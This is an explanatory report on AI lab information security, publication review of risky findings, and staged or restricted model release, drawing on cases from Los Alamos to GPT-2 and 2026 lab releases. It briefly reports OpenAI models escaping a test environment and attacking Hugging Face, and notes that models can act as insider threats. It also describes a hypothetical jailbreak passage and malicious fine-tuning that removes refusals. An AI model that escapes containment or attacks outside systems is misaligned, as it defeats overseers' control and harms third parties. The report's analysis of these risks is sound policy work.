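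At level 4, two people must approve the request, each team has its own encryption keys, and Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique marker that would identify the copy as hers if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the method. Two researchers in a separate facility prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a physical storage device.

From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen can't check the answer she receives. If the other team has misunderstood its own method or left out a detail that matters for her data, she can't tell. At level 5, she can't even ask the authors a follow-up question directly.

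### OpenAI's restrictions

OpenAI introduced a version of this called "information tenting". The Financial Times described it in July 2025, and other outlets summarised the report. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that only staff formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, cites the development of the o1 model as an example. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that OpenAI required fingerprint scans for some office areas, kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers, and blocked unapproved connections to outside networks.

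According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the changes accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. But Design & Reuse reports that OpenAI denied responding to any single incident, and the dates support that denial, since the o1 project was under way in 2024. Tenting wouldn't have prevented distillation, because a rival needs only the answers that customers receive.

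Tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." Maginative says OpenAI later refined the practice. These accounts all come from the Financial Times's unnamed sources, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security protocols after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The models had broken out of a test environment, and hiding information from employees wouldn't have contained them. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies described above took effect before the attack.

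An AI model can be an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues recognised this in March 2026 but left measures aimed specifically at misaligned models for a later draft. A model can also leak secrets without hostile intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a lab's whole codebase may show employees material that the access rules were meant to keep from them.

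### What colleagues miss

Limiting access reduces the number of people who can find errors. Suppose each reader of a safety test has a 10% chance of noticing a serious flaw in it and a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others.

| Number of readers | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 2.0% |
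| 50 | 99% | 4.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how each extra reader adds less benefit than the one before and almost as much risk of a leak. Going from five readers to 20 helps a great deal, but going from 20 to 50 helps much less. In reality, members of one team are likely to overlook the same things, so a few readers from other teams, whom need-to-know rules tend to exclude, may help more than many from the same team.

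Secrecy also makes it harder to compare evidence. Two teams may each dismiss a strange result when someone who saw both results would be worried. Employees can't object to a plan they haven't heard of, and a confidentiality agreement may discourage those who know about it from objecting.

### The dispute at Los Alamos

The best-known dispute over compartmentalization, or dividing secrets among groups of staff, took place at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought scientists had to discuss each other's problems to solve them, and he held a regular colloquium for scientists from different divisions.

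Groves reluctantly accepted fairly free discussion among the scientists, while the army isolated the laboratory by censoring mail and restricting travel. Edward Condon, the associate director, still found the security rules too strict, and they were part of the reason he resigned in 1943 after about six weeks.

In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a danger that secrecy had hidden from workers at the uranium enrichment plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which allows a smaller amount of uranium to start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, Emilio Segrè, noticed that they were handling the uranium unsafely. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to insist that they learn the physics, because Los Alamos couldn't otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety.

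Feynman also recalled a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the calculations were for. The group had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the work to them, they solved nine in three months. He gave most of the credit to the explanation, but he had also recently taken charge, and the group changed its working methods.

Groves had a strong argument too, because the laboratory had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter rules might have limited what he learned, but he worked on the bomb's implosion, so he needed to know much of what he gave away. David Greenglass, a machinist with a narrower job, supplied much cruder sketches. Compartmentalization works better against spies in minor positions than against those at the centre of a project.

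Los Alamos isolated its researchers but let them talk openly with each other. An AI lab would find this compromise hard to copy because its employees live in ordinary cities and often move to competitors. The highest security level for protecting methods would bring back some of that isolation, with travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. But it would also forbid anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so researchers could not discuss their work as openly as those at Los Alamos did.

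### Evidence from AI labs

There is much less evidence from AI labs. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether security measures that would seriously reduce productivity and collaboration were worth it for a particular organisation. Those who favoured strong security generally accepted that it had these drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted the need for security.

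This evidence doesn't show how many mistakes compartmentalization has hidden. The accounts of OpenAI describe frustration and slower work, but no danger like the one at Oak Ridge. Tenting may do little harm to safety, or the people who could have recognised a problem may never have seen it.

### Wide access for safety staff

One proposal is to restrict access to the weights while giving safety staff wide access to everything else. Much safety work, such as reviewing test results, incident reports or plans for the next model, doesn't require a copy of the weights. Researchers can also query a model through a logged internal service that doesn't allow downloads. Letting more employees do this adds very little to the risk that someone steals the model.

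The separation is less clear for research into how models work internally. Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. That rule would seriously burden exploratory work, in which a researcher may want to change the code many times a day. A lab could reduce the burden by approving a standard set of tools in advance, or by letting researchers develop methods on smaller, less sensitive models. Neither would help much with an unexpected problem that appears only in the largest model.

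Wide access also creates a new target for spies, because a safety researcher who can read about every project would be more useful to them than almost anyone else in the lab. Protecting the weights doesn't stop that researcher from describing a training method. Such wide access also conflicts with the highest security level for methods, which forbids anyone to see across the most sensitive compartments. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab face restrictions for similar reasons.

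The proposal is more convincing if "everything else" doesn't include complete training methods. Safety staff often need to know how a change in training affected the model's behaviour, and they can learn this without the details that would let a rival reproduce the method. When a result looks wrong, they should be able to ask for those details, with a second person's approval and a record of the request. If the team that owns the method can refuse without giving anyone a reason, safety staff will be in the same position as Dr. Chen.

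## Deciding which findings to publish

Publication review is the procedure a lab uses to decide whether, when and in what form to make a finding public. Labs rarely describe their own reviews in detail, but public policies and proposals describe enough of the steps to show how a finding moves through a review.

### From a first concern to a decision

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab finds a short passage that, when added to almost any request, makes most companies' chatbots ignore their safeguards. She drafts a paper that includes the passage and explains why it works.

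Someone first has to raise a concern, usually the researcher herself, since few other people have seen the result. But she could lose credit for it if its publication is restricted. To reduce this disincentive, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, advised research leaders in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) to commend people who identify harmful consequences, and to look for such consequences early in a project, before anyone has a finished paper to defend.

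The lab then needs people to assess the concern. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) treats the choice of assessors as separate from the rules they apply. Security staff can judge how attackers would use the passage, and the researcher can explain how hard the result was to find. A product manager knows how much the passage would embarrass the company, but that has no bearing on whether the paper is dangerous.

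Google gave a brief public account of its criteria in 2019, which Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. It weighed the scale of benefits against harms, how unusual the finding was, and what could be done to reduce the harm. For the passage, the assessors would need to answer four more specific questions:

- **Is it new?** If similar passages already circulate online, the paper adds little for attackers.
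- **How easy is it to use?** Anyone can copy a passage of text, whereas a method that requires a large computing cluster would help far fewer people.
- **Can anyone defend against it?** Companies can quickly block the passage on chatbots they host, but they can't update every copy of an open-weight model.
- **How soon would others find it?** If attackers are likely to discover it within weeks, silence protects users only briefly.

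Whittlestone and Ovadya add that attackers must notice a finding and consider it worth their effort before they misuse it. A publicity campaign can therefore increase the risk from a paper.

The assessors can vary what they release, when, and to whom, which gives them more choices than publishing or refusing.

| Decision | What happens to the paper | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The explanation and the passage appear together | Attackers can use the passage before companies block it |
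| Remove details | The explanation appears without the passage | Other researchers can't fully check the result, and skilled attackers may reconstruct it |
| Delay | The whole paper appears after companies have had time to respond | Some open-weight models remain vulnerable |
| Share privately | Affected companies and selected researchers receive the paper | A recipient may leak it, and everyone else has to trust their judgement |
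| Withhold | The paper stays inside the lab | Other companies' chatbots remain vulnerable |

The lab can combine these options. In this case it could warn the other companies privately, wait until they have blocked the passage, and then publish the explanation without it.

A researcher who disagrees with a decision to restrict publication may be able to appeal only to the managers who made it. Outsiders have even less recourse, because they can't contest a restriction they have never heard of.

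### When caution is convenient

Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that labs could cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, since they would have to see a finding to judge whether it is too dangerous to publish. A lab's own assessors may also deceive themselves, because few people at a company will challenge a safety argument that also protects its profits.

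One way to judge why a lab is withholding a finding is to see whether it publishes once the danger has passed. A lab that withholds a dangerous passage until other companies have blocked it is probably worried about misuse. If it still refuses to publish afterwards, it may be protecting its reputation. By this test, DeepMind's six-month embargo on strategic papers looks commercially motivated.

A lab could also record its safety and commercial reasons for withholding a finding separately, and have different people decide on each. The lab could still keep trade secrets, but it would be harder to describe a trade secret as a hazard.

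Publication can serve commercial interests too. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that researchers already choose which results to promote and to whom. If reviewers looked only for reasons to withhold findings, they would miss cases where the company is too eager to announce one.

### What four organisations tried

The Partnership on AI made voluntary recommendations that kept publication as the default. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to treat discussing those consequences as normal. It also asked conferences and journals to consider this discussion in peer review and to have a separate process for papers that raise serious concerns.

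NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already gone further in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. It replaced the requirement with a checklist the following year. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the 2020 statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and found that authors varied in how willing they were to discuss harms alongside benefits. The statements show what researchers were willing to write, but not whether writing them changed what anyone studied or released. Researchers also submitted the statements with papers they had already decided to publish.

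In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that some findings would help others build dangerous systems sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue an idea without worrying at each step whether they could safely share it.

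Secrecy affected work at MIRI even before the announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, later wrote that staff were told not to ask each other about their projects, because a colleague might have to reveal that a secret project existed. At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders said that the research they had kept private had largely failed. They didn't attribute this to the policy, and difficult research often fails, but the policy kept outside experts from seeing the work, and they might have found the problems earlier.

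Conjecture, an AI company in London, published an information-hazard policy in 2022. The policy sorted information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for the company or a chosen group; and public, for anyone. Like MIRI, Conjecture worried mainly about speeding up the development of advanced AI.

There is little evidence on whether either policy reduced risk. Outsiders would see no difference between MIRI or Conjecture withholding a finding that would have sped up a dangerous project and withholding a useless one.

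### Beliefs about risk, and an example from biology

Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that people often disagree about review because they hold different beliefs about three things. The first is the risks, since research can help attackers but restrictions can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. The second is whether restrictions work, since someone else may publish the same finding anyway. The third is whether much more dangerous AI is coming soon, which would make it more sensible to build a review system now.

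These beliefs explain the difference between MIRI and NeurIPS fairly well. MIRI expected very dangerous systems and thought that even general ideas might bring them closer. NeurIPS receives thousands of papers, most of them harmless, so it has less reason to treat secrecy as the default. Researchers can settle some of the disagreement about whether restrictions work, for example by measuring how soon others reproduce a withheld result, but evidence can't settle how much weight to give the concentration of power.

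Biology and computer security have had longer than AI has to develop institutions for these decisions. Specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and dedicated centres help companies share information about security flaws. Whittlestone and Ovadya also mention the boards that review biomedical studies before they begin. A similar board could steer AI researchers away from a dangerous project before it starts, but it would have trouble judging research into general abilities, whose uses are hard to foresee.

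The avian flu dispute shows how difficult it can be to publish a paper without its sensitive details. By 2011, two teams had altered the H5N1 virus to spread through the air between ferrets. An American government advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. But officials found no practical way to give those details to the health researchers who needed them. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board supported publishing both, although a third of the members voting on one of them opposed its publication. Both papers appeared in full that year. A lab that plans to share sensitive findings privately needs to choose the recipients and settle the terms before it has something urgent to send.

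### The ECAISA proposal

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal system, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). It covers research claims about safety and separates the evidence for a claim from the capability that the evidence might reveal. Navaie compares this to medicine, where drug companies publish their trial protocols and side-effect data but not how they make the drug.

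Suppose a lab claims that its monitoring system catches any attempt by a model to hide dangerous behaviour. It tested the system with hundreds of prompts, some of which would help people misuse other models. Under ECAISA, the lab can choose from four levels of disclosure. It can publish everything, or publish the study with the dangerous prompts redacted. It can give the prompts to vetted replicators, who agree not to share them and then repeat the test. Or it can publicly register that it is withholding the prompts, explain why, and release them once the risk has fallen.

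The lab's duties depend on how people will use the claim. For an early idea, the lab only needs to label its conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. For an experiment meant to guide other research, it must also plan the analysis in advance, report failures and provide materials for replication. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs an independent replication or an outside team that tries to break the method. If the lab uses the claim to justify releasing a model, all eight of the code's principles apply.

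A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer for important safety claims. Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes for claims that justify a release.

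The committee must describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider ways to reduce it, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log records the restriction, the kind of material withheld and the members who signed. Anyone can challenge the decision, including outsiders, who have no right of appeal in an ordinary company review. At least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

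The five requirements have two gaps. First, they don't explicitly require a committee to consider how soon others would find the same thing, so it could restrict material that attackers will have within a month. Second, Navaie intends the system to cover commercial confidentiality as well as misuse, but the form's questions are only about misuse. A company with a purely commercial reason for restricting a finding would have to leave part of the form blank or invent a threat.

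Navaie has tested parts of the code but not whether it improves safety. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers alone. In a separate audit, scorers who applied the code to eight papers agreed well with one another (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Navaie also acknowledges that a lab may fall behind others if it is the only one to adopt the code.

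### How OpenAI came to have hundreds of unpublished proofs

OpenAI's 2026 mathematical results raised different questions for publication review, mainly how to release proofs that nobody at the company fully understood and whether the company should have produced them at all.

In May, OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry. It later published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper of nearly 250 pages. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

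The next announcement, on 8 September, was much bigger. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it began using its model on the prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

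The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. OpenAI denied accessing the two men's data. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because checking the proof doesn't reveal where its ideas came from.

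That week, 25 leading mathematicians signed an open letter against rushed announcements. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their complaint that labs left no time to write up results properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They argued that solving problems is a means to understanding, and that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could damage mathematics.

On 21 September, OpenAI announced that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it didn't say which ones. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, rapid progress had led the company to discuss internally how to inform mathematicians. It also said that new mathematics could have many applications, so it needed to develop and deploy these abilities responsibly. That is a reason for caution about the model, but it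 doesn't explain why OpenAI announced the results before it was ready to show them.

### What the mathematicians advised

The advisory group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had asked some of them to form an advisory board, but AGMAI says they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says that members are unpaid and that, apart from confidentiality, they accepted no limits on what they can say in public. The group has no power over OpenAI's decisions.

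AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, began by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Since labs were running such tests anyway, the group also explained how they should release the results.

If a mathematician fully understands a proof, AGMAI wants that person to publish it in the usual way, submit it to a journal and give talks. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI wants the lab to release it promptly but do as much of the preparation as it can. OpenAI published its results a week later, on 6 October. The table compares AGMAI's advice with what the company did, according to press reports.

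| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Published results from a private model |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Publish a summary of the reasoning and the cost | Published some summaries and estimates of computing power |
| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number attempted |
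| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring alternatives run by the community |
| Check proofs formally where possible | Published formal versions of about 300 results |
| Cite earlier work and write clearly | Promised to improve both in future releases |

The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

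These numbers don't give a success rate, because several manuscripts can address the same problem and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. But knowing that the model attempted thousands of problems still helps readers judge its successes.

### Errors and objections

OpenAI had warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts made up about 2% of the release, but that figure includes only problems found within a day.

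Formal checking catches mistakes in a proof's logic, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. It also does little to make a paper readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

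The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the release as a whole. AHM (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's first request, and called the release "a demonstration of power". AGMAI's members hadn't endorsed the results. OpenAI could fairly claim to have drawn on their advice about presentation, but not to have followed their advice about whether to do the work.

Some researchers may respond by sharing less. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Buckmaster said some mathematicians feared they had contributed to the results by using AI tools. These mathematicians might stop using the most advanced tools and talk less about their research in public. Strevens's view of sharing as a contract would predict this.

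Other experts welcomed the results. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who proved the release's claim about the Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If even a fraction of the proofs hold up, OpenAI would have withheld a great deal of knowledge by waiting until every paper was readable.

AGMAI's steps for an initial release cover correctness, credit and clarity, but not whether a result could help someone do harm, which could matter for some mathematics. One of OpenAI's ten earlier results concerned lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data. A result that weakened such a method would need the kind of review the chatbot passage received in the earlier example, with private warnings before publication.

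### Release through "shepherds"

On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results and tried a different approach. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the new work, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three methods of release:

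- For mathematics, OpenAI published the results for anyone to study and explain.
- For computer science, it published the model's output while a group of experts prepared their own explanation. The result was a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. The group included the scientists who had proposed it.
- For physics, it gave the material to a group led by David Gross and let the group decide when to release it.

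OpenAI said it would not seek academic credit. Members of the groups would get credit for their explanations and would make sure the results acknowledged earlier work. This addressed two of the complaints about the October manuscripts. The experts could also choose one result to study carefully, whereas the earlier release had left everyone to search through hundreds.

The computer science release seems the best of the three, because outsiders could examine the result for errors while the experts worked. It still lacked independent verification when TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reported on it. Thore Husfeldt, of the IT University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "fantastic", but said such announcements were destroying many people's ongoing projects.

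The physics release went badly. OpenAI announced that the material included a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that describes the known particles and most of the forces between them, but nobody outside the group could check the claim for about a month. The shepherds said they had neither expected nor asked for the material, and thought it their duty to check it before passing it on. After considerable criticism, they released 1,147 pages.

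*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argued that OpenAI's description was false because the theory in the manuscript has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, and its author had only skimmed some of the text. But a physicist can check whether the field is there, and could have done so in October if the manuscript had been available.

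It is normal to check a surprising result before publishing it, but the shepherds' caution would have made more sense if OpenAI had kept quiet too. Instead, the claim was already public without the evidence. ECAISA's option of registering a restriction now and releasing the material later carries the same risk, because a lab could use the register to advertise an achievement that nobody can examine. The entry should therefore describe what the lab is withholding and why, without presenting the result as established.

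Giving material to selected experts also creates a privileged group. *Getting Access*, an earlier post on the same blog, reports rumours that a small group of American physicists was arranging special access to models and computing power at three leading labs. It also says that some sessions at an invitation-only workshop excluded people connected with the labs because participants feared their ideas would be taken. Both accounts are secondhand, but the workshop participants' fear matches the worry Buckmaster described among mathematicians.

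Altman has since defended the pace of publication, saying on a podcast that OpenAI "should not be sitting on a major fundamental science discovery". Asked whether it had more unpublished breakthroughs, he replied, "We do. Of course." TechRadar notes that this led to accusations of gatekeeping. OpenAI may simply be checking those results, but a public log like the one Navaie proposes would let outsiders see how many it is holding back and why.

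## Releasing models in stages or to selected users

A lab can't take back what people have learned from a paper, but it can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers. It can also choose who uses the model and monitor what they do. Researchers call this structured access. In a staged release, a lab makes a model available in steps and observes the effects between them.

### From internal models to open weights

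*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that only the developer can use to systems whose components are all publicly downloadable. More open systems are easier to audit but harder to control. The table uses a similar scale.

| Who can use the model | What outsiders can check | What outsiders can misuse | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
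| Staff only | Only what the lab publishes about it | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights | Yes |
| Vetted testers | Its answers and actions, sometimes with safeguards off | Abilities the public can't reach, if a tester abuses the access | Yes, by closing accounts |
| The public, through a monitored service | Its answers and actions with safeguards on | Whatever gets past the safeguards | Yes, except for answers that users have saved |
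| Researchers with deeper access | The effects of further training, and sometimes its internal activity | Customised versions with weaker safeguards | Yes, if the lab hosts the model |
| Anyone, by download | The weights themselves, but not unpublished training data | Everything the model can do, with safeguards removed | No |

Users who can only send requests to a model may still discover details the lab withheld. Solaiman reports that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by using the company's paid service and a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI.

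A lab can try to limit downloadable weights to approved researchers, but it can't see whether they share the weights with others. Meta lost control of Llama this way. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. A lab that wants time between release stages therefore has to keep the weights secure until the last stage.

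### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is the classic example of a staged release. The model, trained on text from 8 million web pages, could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automatically produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It published the smallest of four versions and withheld the others, along with the training data and code.

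| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four versions, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | A report and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting the model's output |

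OpenAI first described a staged release in May. In its February announcement, it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It also admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the implications.

OpenAI then looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divided potential misusers into people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Some forum members discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear case of anyone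 sharing malicious code.

Solaiman and colleagues thought that media coverage of the launch had prompted the discussions, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the people the company was worried about. They also acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would probably miss the most capable groups, such as state agencies, which don't need to plan on public forums.

### What the delay revealed

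OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions before releasing them to the public. Under its standard agreement, a partner could not pass the model on, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds.

Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the two largest made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

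OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but most of the posts it flagged could still be written by people. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector also misjudged 5% of the posts that people wrote. It would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would come from GPT-2. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, 91% of the flagged posts in this example would come from GPT-2.

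### Replications and criticism

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a version with 1.5 billion parameters and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Leahy's model was also much worse than OpenAI's, although he had used at least as much hardware. It scored 109 on a test where GPT-2 scored 8.6 and lower is better, according to *Addendum*, his note on the evaluation. He thought the mistakes that caused this were easy to fix, and worried that someone could use his model as a head start.

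Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 with colleagues and published their weights before OpenAI published the full model. *OpenGPT-2* reports results similar to GPT-2's on most tests, for about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students had no previous experience with language models, so they concluded that many other people could do the same. They published the weights partly because researchers could use a large model to detect machine-written text.

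Their release lowered the marginal risk of OpenAI's last step. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Many researchers had disliked the plan from the start. In a tweet quoted by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl complained that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing others from replicating it. Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which governments have to restrict, from deceptive ones such as photo editing, which lose most of their power once people know about them. On this view, wide release makes people more sceptical of what they read.

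Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, since even an example OpenAI had picked itself described unicorns with four horns. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date. The Gradient's reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

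OpenAI's example influenced other developers. Crootof (2019) notes in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest version of GROVER, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. AI21 Labs released a text generator with 345 million parameters on the grounds that models of that size were already public. Salesforce, however, released its large language model with an analysis of the social effects of such models.

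Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, later had doubts about it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all the predicted misuses happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He suspected that the slow release had led to more replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By his rough estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, so no developer could have restricted the technology for long.

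GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage however OpenAI released it, so the lack of visible misuse doesn't show that releasing it in stages worked. The delay produced some useful measurements, but most came from the partners and from OpenAI's own tests, which the company could have run without releasing the smaller versions to the public.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 without the months-long staged release it had used for GPT-2. Because it could not take the weights back if people misused them, it tried before the release to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

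The researchers trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For cybersecurity, they used exercises in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

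This is a much better test of an open-weight model than one with the safeguards on, because users can remove them. But it only shows what OpenAI could get gpt-oss to do in 2025. Someone with a better training method can try again years later with the same weights. The test also didn't cover harms outside the two fields, such as fraud.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Programs called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service notifies the user. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

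Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that it is available to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and to some biology researchers. Access starts through Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government. By June, the programme had about 200 partner organisations in more than 15 countries. Users of an earlier version of the model had reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic says a broader "trusted access program" will follow.

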